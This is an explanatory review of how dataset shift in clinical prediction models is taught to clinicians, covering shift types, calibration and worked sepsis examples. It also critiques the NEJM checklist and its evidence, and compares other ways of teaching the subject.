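# How dataset shift is explained to clinicians and other domain experts

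## What is dataset shift?

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. Suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates each patient's risk of death, built several years ago from other hospitals' records. If this hospital's patients are older, or treatment has improved since then, the estimates can be wrong even though the software hasn't changed. Most statistical writing uses the term for any such mismatch, but Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, count only mismatches that make the model perform worse. The broader definition is more useful because many mismatches do no harm.

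In a national survey, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 2025). Hospitals most often use these models to estimate inpatients' risks.

### How a model learns from past records

Developers build a clinical prediction model from a table of past patients, with one patient per row. Some columns hold the inputs, X, which are what staff knew at the time, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Another column holds the outcome, Y, which is what happened next or what the diagnosis proved to be. The developers look for a formula, f, that uses X to make a good guess at Y.

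*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes how developers choose a prediction formula. A loss function measures each error, for instance as the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction, (Y − f(X))². The developers average the loss over all n patients in the table, (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², and keep the candidate formula with the smallest average. They want a small average error on new patients, but they cannot compute that, so they use the average over past patients instead. This is a good substitute only if future patients come from the same population.

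A formula can also fit the old cases closely but fail on new ones, which statisticians call overfitting. Developers check for it by fitting the model on some patients and scoring it on others they held back, usually chosen at random. This check can't detect dataset shift, because a random split draws both groups from the same hospitals, years and scanners, so the score estimates how the model will do on more patients like these.

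Dockès and colleagues illustrate dataset shift with a 2017 competition in which entrants predicted, from a CT scan, whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers, and the organisers had excluded anyone with a recent illness such as pneumonia. If a hospital used a winning entry on all its patients, the model might therefore mistake signs of another disease for cancer. Dockès and colleagues do not report anyone testing this.

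External validation, which means testing the model on patients from another place or a later period, is only a partial remedy. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, as Dockès and colleagues note, then independently collected datasets will all underrepresent them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that each external test is a snapshot of one setting at one time, so passing it does not establish that a model is valid anywhere else.

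### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the data changes. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is the chance of the outcome among patients with a particular set of inputs, which is what a prediction model tries to estimate.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital may see more 80-year-olds than before, while an 80-year-old with given test results still runs the same risk. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), a model can in principle be used unchanged if it is flexible enough and its development data covered the kinds of patient who now turn up. When those conditions fail, the model performs worse. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict who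 smoked, using data from 90,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Models trained on younger volunteers did worse on older ones than models trained on people of that age. For an out-of-distribution case, meaning a patient unlike any in the development data, there is no guarantee that the model will work.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the way cases and non-cases look, stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) use flu season as their example in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Influenza looks much the same in January and July, but far fewer people have it in July. Newcomers are often confused that P(Y|X) changes too, since the same cough and fever are weaker evidence of flu in July. This change follows Bayes' rule, so anyone who knows the new frequency of the disease can correct the model's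 estimates without refitting the model.

In concept shift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, P(Y|X), changes, and no general rule predicts how. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination to predict who would die. After mass vaccination, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk, because a patient of the same age with the same scan was now more likely to survive. If vaccination is not among the inputs, staff can't detect the change from the inputs and would have to compare predictions with actual deaths. The paper discusses this case under "data shift", which shows how loosely people use these terms.

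The names for types of dataset shift vary. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) call label shift "prior probability shift" in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*. Castro and colleagues prefer "population shift", "prevalence shift" and "annotation shift" as rough clinical counterparts of covariate, label and concept shift. Their annotation shift covers the case in which two centres grade the same scan by different standards and so record different answers.

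Shift can also come from a change in how records are kept, even if the patients stay much the same. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied more than 40,000 patients of one American medical centre from 2008 to 2019. During that time, American hospitals switched from one version of the international diagnosis codes (ICD-9, about 13,000 codes) to the next (ICD-10, about 68,000). Even after the researchers grouped both sets of codes into common chapters, the years fell into two clusters, before and after the switch. The accuracy of models that predicted death in hospital also differed between these two periods.

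### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Whether a shift did harm depends on how performance is measured, because a shift can affect the common measures differently. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The AUROC, also called the c-statistic, measures this by pairing each patient who had the outcome with each patient who did not. It is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

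Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 of them will have the event. Halving every estimate would not change the ranking or the AUROC, but the model would no longer be well calibrated.

Errors in predicted risk matter because doctors use these predictions to decide whom to treat. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. The Framingham model ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, the usual threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

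Many models don't show a number and only raise an alert when the predicted risk passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that trigger the alert, and specificity is the share of non-cases that do not. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. Nurses and doctors notice this value most directly, and it also depends on a factor outside the model, how common the condition is.

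### A sepsis alert when sepsis becomes rarer

Take an invented alert for sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to an infection, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At first 10% of patients have sepsis. Later the figure falls to 5%, while septic and non-septic patients look just as they did. This is pure label shift. For every 1,000 patients the counts are:

| | Sepsis in 10% | Sepsis in 5% |
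| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 50 |
| True alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 10 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 950 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 90 | 95 |
| All alerts | 170 | 135 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 40/135 = 30% |

The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

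Odds make the mental arithmetic easier. An alert is eight times as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. Odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19, a probability of 30%.

Nearly half the alerts used to be right, but now fewer than a third are, even though the software hasn't changed. Someone who only counted alerts would see them fall from 170 to 135 and might conclude that things were improving. The AUROC would stay the same, because it compares cases with non-cases regardless of how many there are of each. To find the change, someone has to check whether the alerts were right.

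Suppose the screen had also displayed "47% risk" beside each alert. That number was right before the shift and is now too high, so the model has lost calibration but kept its discrimination. Recalibration corrects the number by adjusting the model's output scale without refitting the model. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a real example, a model that predicts coronary artery damage in children with Kawasaki disease. This damage occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese cohort and 9.7% in another. The researchers corrected the mismatch by changing one constant in the formula, which moves all the estimates up or down together without changing how patients are ranked. On the sepsis ward, the same correction would make the displayed risk accurate, but the alerts would be right half the time again only if the hospital also raised the threshold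 and accepted more missed cases.

The table simplifies what happens on real wards. If sepsis became rarer because the hospital now admits milder cases, the patients with sepsis would also be different, and the sensitivity would probably not stay at 80%.

### What real models did

As in the invented example, models in practice commonly keep ranking patients about as well while their risk estimates drift. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and in their 2023 paper Van Calster and colleagues describe a check of it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no steady decline. Two shifts seem to explain the widening gap between predicted and actual deaths. Patients were older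 and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which would push the predictions up (covariate shift), while better surgery and aftercare probably lowered the death rate among patients with the same inputs (concept shift).

The choice of algorithm offers little protection. The same paper describes several models for kidney injury, including a logistic regression and a neural network, which researchers built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed to 2012. All of them kept a c-statistic of around 0.75 but increasingly overestimated risk as the injury became less common, falling from 7.7% to 6.2% of patients. In a newer case, *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tracks a model of severe tooth loss in American adults from 2016 to 2024. Its AUROC slipped from 0.864 to 0.850, while the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by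 2024 only 79 people had the condition for every 100 the model predicted.

Dataset shift can also reduce a model's discrimination. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict death within two weeks from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of orders changed for BNP, a blood test for heart strain, and D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, and the model's AUROC dropped by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease.

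Two of the hospitals in the same study also replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a much more sensitive one. This change seems more serious, but the researchers found no measurable shift. Finlayson and colleagues list the adoption of high-sensitivity troponin tests among their examples of dataset shift. Both can be right, since a model that relies heavily on troponin might perform worse after such a change even though this one did not.

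COVID-19 tested on a larger scale whether a model gets worse when its inputs change. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a chest X-ray classifier over 239,235 images from a Canadian hospital group. The first wave changed the images in ways obvious to radiologists, and a statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change after some delay, but the classifier's AUROC barely moved. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports a similar result for a tool that helps doctors decide on blood cultures. Over a year, its patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data, but its AUROC of 0.78 was in line with earlier tests.

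The X-ray result deserves some caution because its AUROC is an average over 14 findings. When Kore and colleagues simulated shifts by changing the patient mix, scores for single findings moved more than the averages did. They also point out that routine checks can miss a shift. If a hospital tests its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, the monthly score will stay the same when its patients change from mostly men to mostly women, however badly the model does on women.

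### Who oversees a model day to day

The doctor or nurse who receives a system's output is usually the first person who could notice dataset shift. Finlayson and colleagues write that clinicians who use these systems are "generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems". Hospitals often also have a governance committee that approves, monitors and withdraws AI systems. When Chang and colleagues asked hospitals with predictive models who was accountable for evaluating the models, 66% named a dedicated AI committee or task force, 60% named the heads of departments or divisions, and 41% named IT staff. About three-quarters named more than one of these. The results have no category for statisticians, though some committees surely include one.

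Accountability for a patient depends on clinical rank, but the people who understand the mathematics of predictive models mostly work elsewhere. Among hospitals that use these models, 80% get at least some of them from the company that supplies their electronic records. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that employers and educators seldom require or test clinicians' ability to interpret external validation statistics. Dolin and colleagues describe the checks made after a model goes live as often manual and sporadic, and based on averages. They warn that by the time clinicians detect a decline in performance this way, it may already have harmed patients.

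## What did the New England Journal letter tell clinicians to do?

Finlayson and colleagues wrote their July 2021 letter for clinicians who use AI systems. Most of its four pages are a checklist, in table form, of 14 kinds of change that can make a model fail.

Finlayson and colleagues open with a case from the University of Michigan's hospital, which in April 2020 switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic records, because the pandemic had set off spurious alerts. The letter gives two explanations for these alerts but does not separate them. One is that the mix of patients had changed, which would be covariate shift. The other is that fever had become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. A nurse deciding whether to report the alerts doesn't need to know which shift occurred, but the people choosing a remedy do, because a good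 model may need no change after covariate shift.

The letter counts only harmful mismatches as dataset shift, so someone has to measure the model's performance to know whether a new scanner has caused it. The checklist avoids this problem in practice because its questions are about changes in the hospital, which staff can often see before anyone measures performance.

### The 14 questions

Instead of using the statisticians' categories, Finlayson and colleagues sort shifts by where the change comes from: technology, population and setting, or behaviour. In condensed form, the questions are:

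| Group | What may have changed? | Example | What frontline clinicians should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Devices that collect the data | A hip-fracture model relied on particular X-ray scanners | Flag changes in how staff collect data |
| Technology | How the hospital codes and stores data | ICD-10 diagnosis codes replace ICD-9 | Flag new templates and habits that the IT department may miss |
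| Technology | Record software | An update alters the definition of a variable | Flag wrongly mapped variables and models that behave differently |
| Population and setting | Kinds of patient | An urban hospital takes over rural practices | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees |
| Population and setting | Place of use | A model from a teaching hospital moves to a community one | Flag outputs that make less sense in the new place |
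| Population and setting | Treatments | Statins make heart-risk models inaccurate | Flag risks that are consistently too high or too low |
| Population and setting | How common the disease is | Hospitals differ in their rates of pneumonia | Flag the same errors in particular groups of patients |
| Population and setting | Season | Influenza | Flag the same errors at particular times of year |
| Population and setting | New diseases and other shocks | Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity, missed the swine flu epidemic | Flag models that a recent event may affect |
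| Behaviour | Payment and other incentives | Higher payment for sepsis led to more recorded sepsis | Flag models that depend on diagnosis codes |
| Behaviour | What patients do | People without symptoms seek tests after a celebrity's diagnosis | Flag models that such trends may affect |
| Behaviour | Clinical practice | New sets of standard test orders; ink marks on skin | Flag subtle changes in practice |
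| Behaviour | Medical definitions | A new psychiatric manual redefined autism | Flag models that need checking again |
| Behaviour | Reliance on the model itself | Radiologists using a mammography aid found fewer cancers | Know what the system is for and watch for their own biases |

The original table also lists remedies, and retraining appears in all 14 rows. Some rows list alternatives, such as recalibration or separate models for different seasons. Only the row on new diseases includes switching the model off, as Michigan did. A hospital that bought its model may be unable to retrain it, and for that case Finlayson and colleagues suggest little beyond working with the developer.

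### What clinicians and the committee each do

Clinicians should watch for model predictions that don't fit their own judgment and often ask whether their own practice is unusual or has recently changed. If so, they should report it to the governance committee.

Some items on the checklist are much harder for clinicians to report than others. Anyone on a ward can see a new scanner or a new set of standard orders. Flagging a model that depends on diagnosis codes is harder, because the clinician has to know which inputs the model uses. For the rows on treatments, disease rates and seasons, clinicians have to notice that a model consistently overestimates or underestimates risk. That is a judgment about calibration, and it takes many patients to make.

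The invented sepsis alert's share of correct alerts fell from 47% to 30%. A nurse who handled 20 alerts would expect about 9 to be right before the change and 6 after it. But even without a change, 6 or fewer would be right about one time in ten. The nurse could also be wrong about a particular patient. Finlayson and colleagues give no method for telling these possibilities apart, so a clinician's report works best as a reason to check. They want such reports to lead to a more formal review by the committee.

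The committee should make it easy to report concerns, and should tell whoever raised one that it has noted the concern and, where appropriate, acted. It should also monitor the model. Depending on the row of the table, this means tracking accuracy and calibration, the mix of patients and diagnoses, or the groups of patients for whom the model does worse. It should have the IT department warn it of changes to any data that feed a model, and should ask clinical departments about upcoming changes in practice.

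Before a model is used in a new clinical setting, the committee should consider local validation, which means running the model on the hospital's own patients without showing staff its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe this step as the bridge between the bench and the bedside. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) gives a fuller framework for the committee's half of the work, which covers both preventing a decline in performance and responding to one that has already happened.

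### When a hospital changes its record software

One row of the checklist covers new software or infrastructure on which the model relies. For example, a new records platform, or even a routine update, can change the definition of a variable, so that the model receives different data from what it was trained on. Before the switch, the committee should review how each model input maps onto the new system. Afterwards, it should monitor the inputs and outputs for statistical changes. Clinicians should flag mapping errors and any model that seems to behave differently. If one does, people from several disciplines look for the cause, then correct the mapping, retrain the model, or both.

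For the example in this row, *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) cites *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), a study of 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. In 2008 the hospital replaced its intensive-care record software, and every measurement got a new code. The code for heart rate, for instance, changed from 211 to 220045.

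For each year from 2003, the researchers trained models on all the earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. One type of model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), predicted which patients would die in intensive care. Its AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year, even though the researchers retrained it every year. When they used expert knowledge to group the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that codes 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate, the largest fall shrank to 0.06.

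This study shows why some checks belong to the committee rather than to clinicians. A nurse would have seen a heart rate on the screen both before and after the switch, but a model that read heart rate from code 211 would have received no values afterward. Clinicians could at most have noticed odd predictions. The useful check was a review of the mapping before the new software went live, which the checklist assigns to the committee.

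Most researchers who use this database could not have found the problem, because the public version protects patients' privacy by moving each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. Nobody can use those dates to train on early years and test on later ones. Nestor and colleagues had special permission to see the real years. The random forest on raw inputs scored 0.82 when they mixed the years at random, as is usual, but averaged 0.76 over the real test years.

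### When treatment improves

Another row covers new treatments, or a new standard of care, for the patients whose risk the model predicts. The example is statins, which lower cholesterol and make models of cardiovascular risk inaccurate. The committee monitors accuracy and calibration, clinicians flag consistent errors in the predicted risks, and the remedy is to retrain the model on data collected after the new treatment was introduced.

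The cited study doesn't support the example. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, used the records of almost 3.9 million patients in England. They built a model with the same method as the QRISK3 risk score, using people who entered the data before 2010, and tested it on people who entered later. It substantially overestimated the later group's risk because cardiovascular disease was becoming less common. When they added calendar year to the model, the average predicted five-year risk fell by 36% in women and 33% in men.

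Pate and colleagues then estimated what the risks would have been if nobody had started statins during the study. Risk still fell by 33% in both sexes. Only about 1% to 2% of patients started statins each year, and the drugs cut a patient's risk by 20% to 30%, so statins could not have caused a fall that large. Pate and colleagues conclude that statins do not explain the trend, and they don't know what does. In the supplement, Finlayson and colleagues write that the miscalibration "could be best attributed to the adoption of statins", which is close to the opposite of what Pate and colleagues found.

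The general point still holds, since better treatment can make a model overestimate risk, but the remedy is more doubtful. Pate and colleagues warn that if statins had caused the fall, a model updated to the lower risks would lead doctors to advise patients against taking statins. When doctors use a model to decide who gets a treatment, they need to know each patient's risk without it, and retraining on recently treated patients can hide that risk. The checklist does not include this warning.

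### How well the other examples hold up

For the row on new clinical settings, the strongest example is a model of rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease. Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues trained it at a university clinic in San Francisco to predict whether a patient's disease would be under control at the next visit (*Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data*, 2019). The AUROC was 0.91 on 116 other patients of the clinic, but 0.74 on 117 patients of a safety-net hospital, which treats people whatever their means. At the university clinic, 51% of the patients were white and 63% had received the newer biologic drugs, compared with 12% and 29% at the safety-net hospital. The typical gap between visits was 100 days at the clinic and 180 at the hospital. We can't tell from the study which of these differences lowered the AUROC.

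The researchers also tried the checklist's suggested remedy, training or tuning with local data, but it didn't help. A model trained only on 125 of the safety-net hospital's own patients reached 0.62, and the university's model stayed at 0.74 after tuning on the same patients. The researchers suspect that 125 patients were too few. For a small hospital, then, an imperfect model from elsewhere may be the best one available, and Norgeot and colleagues called the 0.74 promising.

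The row on disease rates cites a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained it on images from two institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was the misleading number, because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking the images by institution alone would have scored 0.861. A neural network can identify the institution almost perfectly from the X-ray alone.

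On Mount Sinai patients alone the model scored only 0.805, and on National Institutes of Health patients alone 0.733. Doctors at either place would never have seen it score 0.931, and it did no worse in Indiana than it did for them. Recalibration, which the checklist lists first for this row, would not stop a model from using the hospital as a clue.

A similar shortcut lies behind the hip-fracture example. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model that detected fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When they tested it on patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, symptoms, scanner and other hospital details, the AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Finlayson and colleagues infer that a new scanner could suddenly break such a model. That is plausible, but the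 study didn't test a change of scanner. Not all image models take this shortcut. When Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on another group's hip-fracture model, with fewer details to match on, its AUROC stayed at 0.99.

The skin example is the cleanest experiment of the set, because the researchers photographed the same moles with and without surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma detector approved for sale in Europe on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The detector wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles without markings, 58 with surgical marker drawn on the skin, and 3 when the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures. It may have learned to treat ink as a warning sign because melanomas in the training images were marked more often than harmless moles. For changes in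 clinical practice, the checklist suggests retraining or redesigning the model. The researchers gave simpler advice, which was to avoid markings in images meant for the detector.

The evidence on diagnosis codes is extensive but indirect. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, followed the insurance claims of some 22 million Americans a month through the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. In two common software systems that group the codes into categories, about 16% of the categories grew or shrank by at least 20% at the switch. One system's heart attack category grew by 131.5% because it began to include a type of heart attack it had previously left out. The other system already included that type and showed no meaningful change.

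In a third system, which has only 19 broad chapters, no category moved by as much as 20%. Finlayson and colleagues quote the "1 in 6" figure without mentioning this, so a reader may not realise that the size of the shift depends on how a model groups its codes. The checklist's remedy is to retrain when old data cannot be mapped directly to the new format. Ellis and colleagues tested no AI model, but their study does show how often this remedy would apply, since only 5% of ICD-9 codes have a one-to-one match in ICD-10.

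Payment rules can change the same records. According to the supplement, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after the US government's health insurer introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, while the reported death rate among these patients fell. A model trained on the earlier records would have learned from a smaller and sicker group of patients.

The row on clinical practice also covers changes in when doctors order tests, which can alter a model's output. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined the laboratory tests of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), when the test was ordered predicted three-year survival better than its result did. A likely reason is that a doctor who orders a test in the middle of the night is already worried about the patient. If the hospital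 later makes that test routine, the order no longer carries this information, and a model that relies on it will overestimate risk. The drop that Subasri and colleagues found at one Toronto hospital, when the number of BNP and D-dimer orders changed, may be an example.

Finlayson and colleagues give the figure as "up to 86%" instead of 68%. In the original study, 86% is the share of tests for which the mere existence of an order was associated with survival. The error doesn't change the lesson, but it and the statin example are reasons to check the supplement's numbers against the studies before teaching from it.

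### The checklist as a teaching text

The letter teaches well mainly because it starts from things clinicians already know. A doctor who has never heard of covariate shift can still say whether the laboratory has a new troponin test or the hospital has taken over another practice. The letter uses no formulas, and it gives a concrete case and a person to tell for each question. The grouping also reminds readers that a model can fail because of a decision made far from the bedside, such as a change in payment rules.

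Finlayson and colleagues tell committees to monitor accuracy and calibration, but not how often, on how many patients, or how large a drop should lead them to act. They also don't rank the 14 causes by how likely each is to do harm. In a busy hospital, something on the list will have changed in almost any month, and many such changes are harmless. The chest X-ray classifier in Canada, for example, maintained its performance through the first wave of COVID-19. A committee that investigated every change would soon run out of time, so it would have to set its own priorities.

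The authors' positions help explain the letter's advice and its slant. The eight authors come from medical schools, law schools, Johns Hopkins University and a company. One chairs the Michigan committee that withdrew the sepsis alert, which probably accounts for the practical detail about reporting and replying. Suchi Saria, the corresponding author, gives her affiliation as Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company. The letter recommends software that monitors models automatically and "shift-stable" algorithms, meant to ignore patterns peculiar to one site. Saria is an author on every paper the supplement cites for the shift-stable algorithms. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and the journal published disclosure forms with the letter, but readers get no independent evidence that these methods work in hospitals.

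The letter and its supplement report no trial of the checklist, and nobody appears to have published one since. Later writers have mostly repeated the advice. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a 2024 review, retells the sepsis case and asks clinicians to stay vigilant and report disagreements with the model. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* credits the letter with identifying an underappreciated problem and adds that clinicians may lack the knowledge to recognise it. *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings* (2025) presents a separate checklist and does not test this one. It is still unknown whether clinicians who have read the 14 questions catch failing models sooner than those who haven't.

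## How else is shift explained to people who are not statisticians?

The 2021 letter explains dataset shift through a checklist. Other explanations use local anecdotes, the history of an old computer program, causal diagrams, simulated patients and the vocabulary of epidemiology. Some require much more of the reader than others, and they prepare readers for different tasks.

### Plain language and local anecdotes

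*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains shift by comparing a model with a doctor whose experience doesn't fit a new situation. The doctor is outside a "comfort zone" and proceeds cautiously, but a model may not recognise the change and can keep making wrong predictions with confidence. Clinicians can learn from this comparison why staff have to be cautious when the model isn't, but not how to detect a shift.

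*Shift Happens* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2021) is a short article for Mayo Clinic Platform, the digital-health arm of an American hospital group. It condenses the letter's list and adds failures from Mayo's own hospitals. In one case, Mayo gave a vendor's stroke detector the CT scans of ten patients known to have had strokes, and it detected one of the ten strokes. Mayo's physicists had cut the radiation dose to 25% of the industry standard, which changed the amount of noise in the images, and the vendor had not trained the detector on such scans.

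Any hospital could copy that test, but ten known cases can reveal a severe failure and still miss a modest decline. A detector that finds only 80% of strokes would still find at least nine of the ten in more than a third of such tests.

The article's definition is narrower than its examples. Halamka and Cerrato describe dataset shift as a change in the data over time, which most writers call drift. But Mayo's scans differed from the vendor's before Mayo first used the detector. In another of their examples, a palliative care model built on community patients did poorly among the sicker patients of a specialist hospital, and that difference also existed before the model was used there. A reader who remembers only the definition might watch for changes over time but not test the model before first using it.

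A follow-up by Halamka and Cerrato (2022), *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, retells an experiment by the news outlet STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The investigators trained a sepsis model on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 at a Boston hospital. Its AUROC fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015. Halamka and Cerrato blame the hospital's switch to ICD-10 codes in 2015 and its later mergers, including one in 2019. The 2019 merger can't explain a decline by 2015, and the code switch came too late to explain much of it. They also mistake an AUROC of 1.0 for 100% accuracy.

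The follow-up ends with a proposal from Nigam Shah of Stanford that vendors state how fast a model's AUROC declines and how often to retrain it. Hospital staff would find a retraining schedule easy to follow, but it suits gradual drift better than a sudden change such as new record software, which can break a model the day after retraining.

### A diagnostic program from the 1970s

*Mind the Gap*, a 2024 essay by Lea and Jones in the New England Journal of Medicine, explains shift through AAPHelp, a program that diagnosed the cause of sudden abdominal pain. In 1971, Tim de Dombal's team tested the program on about 300 patients in Leeds, England, and it was right in 91.8% of cases, more often than senior clinicians. When researchers tried it in Copenhagen in 1976, its accuracy was 65%. A country doctor's blog post, *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*, quotes this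 account at length.

Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà vu in healthcare AI*, describe a diagnostic program that ran on a 4.7-tonne computer. A clinician filled in a structured paper form, staff entered the answers, and up to 20 minutes later the computer produced a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. The program was a naive Bayes classifier. It had learned from past patients how common each disease was and how often patients with that disease had each symptom. For a new patient, it multiplied the relevant numbers for each disease, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

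This design helps explain what went wrong in Copenhagen. The typical picture of pancreatitis differed there, possibly because of different drinking habits, so the stored symptom frequencies were wrong. People also described their pain differently, which changed the answers on the form. The two hospitals defined "acute abdomen" differently too. The Leeds data left out patients with salpingitis (infected fallopian tubes) or urinary stones, whom the Copenhagen data included. A program built without data on a disease has no symptom frequencies for it and can't diagnose it. If such patients made up 15 in every 100, even an otherwise perfect program could diagnose at most 85 correctly.

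A clinician who has read this history can ask whether two hospitals define a condition in the same way. Hardly anyone would think to ask that after hearing only that the hospitals have "different patients". The difference in definitions is easily lost in retelling. Lilford's *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, a summary of the essay for a research centre's blog, attributes the failure to different ages, referral patterns and gender mix, among other things, but does not mention definitions or language.

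According to Wong and colleagues, the Leeds team later used larger and more varied data from several countries, and in studies of more than 15,000 patients the differences between sites were much smaller. Lilford quotes Lea and Jones, who call this remedy "expensive, laborious and incomplete".

At a Scottish centre, the program's accuracy fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, while resident doctors' accuracy stayed stable. Wong and colleagues present this as one of the first known examples of data drift. But one of them, who worked on the original program, recalls an unpublished finding that clinicians gradually stopped using it for obvious cases. If so, part of the fall came from harder cases, and the program may have been no worse than before on any given patient. Anyone reviewing a modern system's record needs to know which patients staff use it for.

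### A causal diagram, step by step

Anecdotes show that shifts happen, while a causal diagram helps readers work out which parts of a model a particular change will break. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) starts with an invented case in which a sepsis model does badly at a second hospital, where the input data look different. The team treats this as covariate shift and gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, but the model barely improves. The team cannot tell from the statistics alone whether the patients or the monitors differ. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

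Their worked example is about predicting who has lung cancer. In simplified form the diagram is:

smoking → lung cancer → weight loss ← screening policy

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first would change how likely the second is, with everything else held constant. For example, smoking raises the risk of cancer, and cancer causes weight loss. The full diagram also includes age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status, which affect both smoking and cancer.

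Butler and colleagues draw screening policy as a square, which marks a setting that can differ between datasets. Suppose doctors screen people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked, and the health service then extends screening to other ages and to people who never smoked. Doctors will find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. The arrow from the square to weight loss represents this effect.

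The next step is to look at which items have an arrow from the square. Weight loss has one, so its link with cancer may change. Lung cancer has none, so the diagram implies that the risk of cancer for a person with a given smoking history stays the same. Some invented numbers for 1,000 smokers of the same age show the consequence:

| | Before wider screening | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with lung cancer | 20 | 20 |
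| Of these, people with marked weight loss | 12 | 6 |
| People without cancer who have marked weight loss | 49 | 49 |
| Risk of cancer with weight loss | 12/61 = 20% | 6/55 = 11% |
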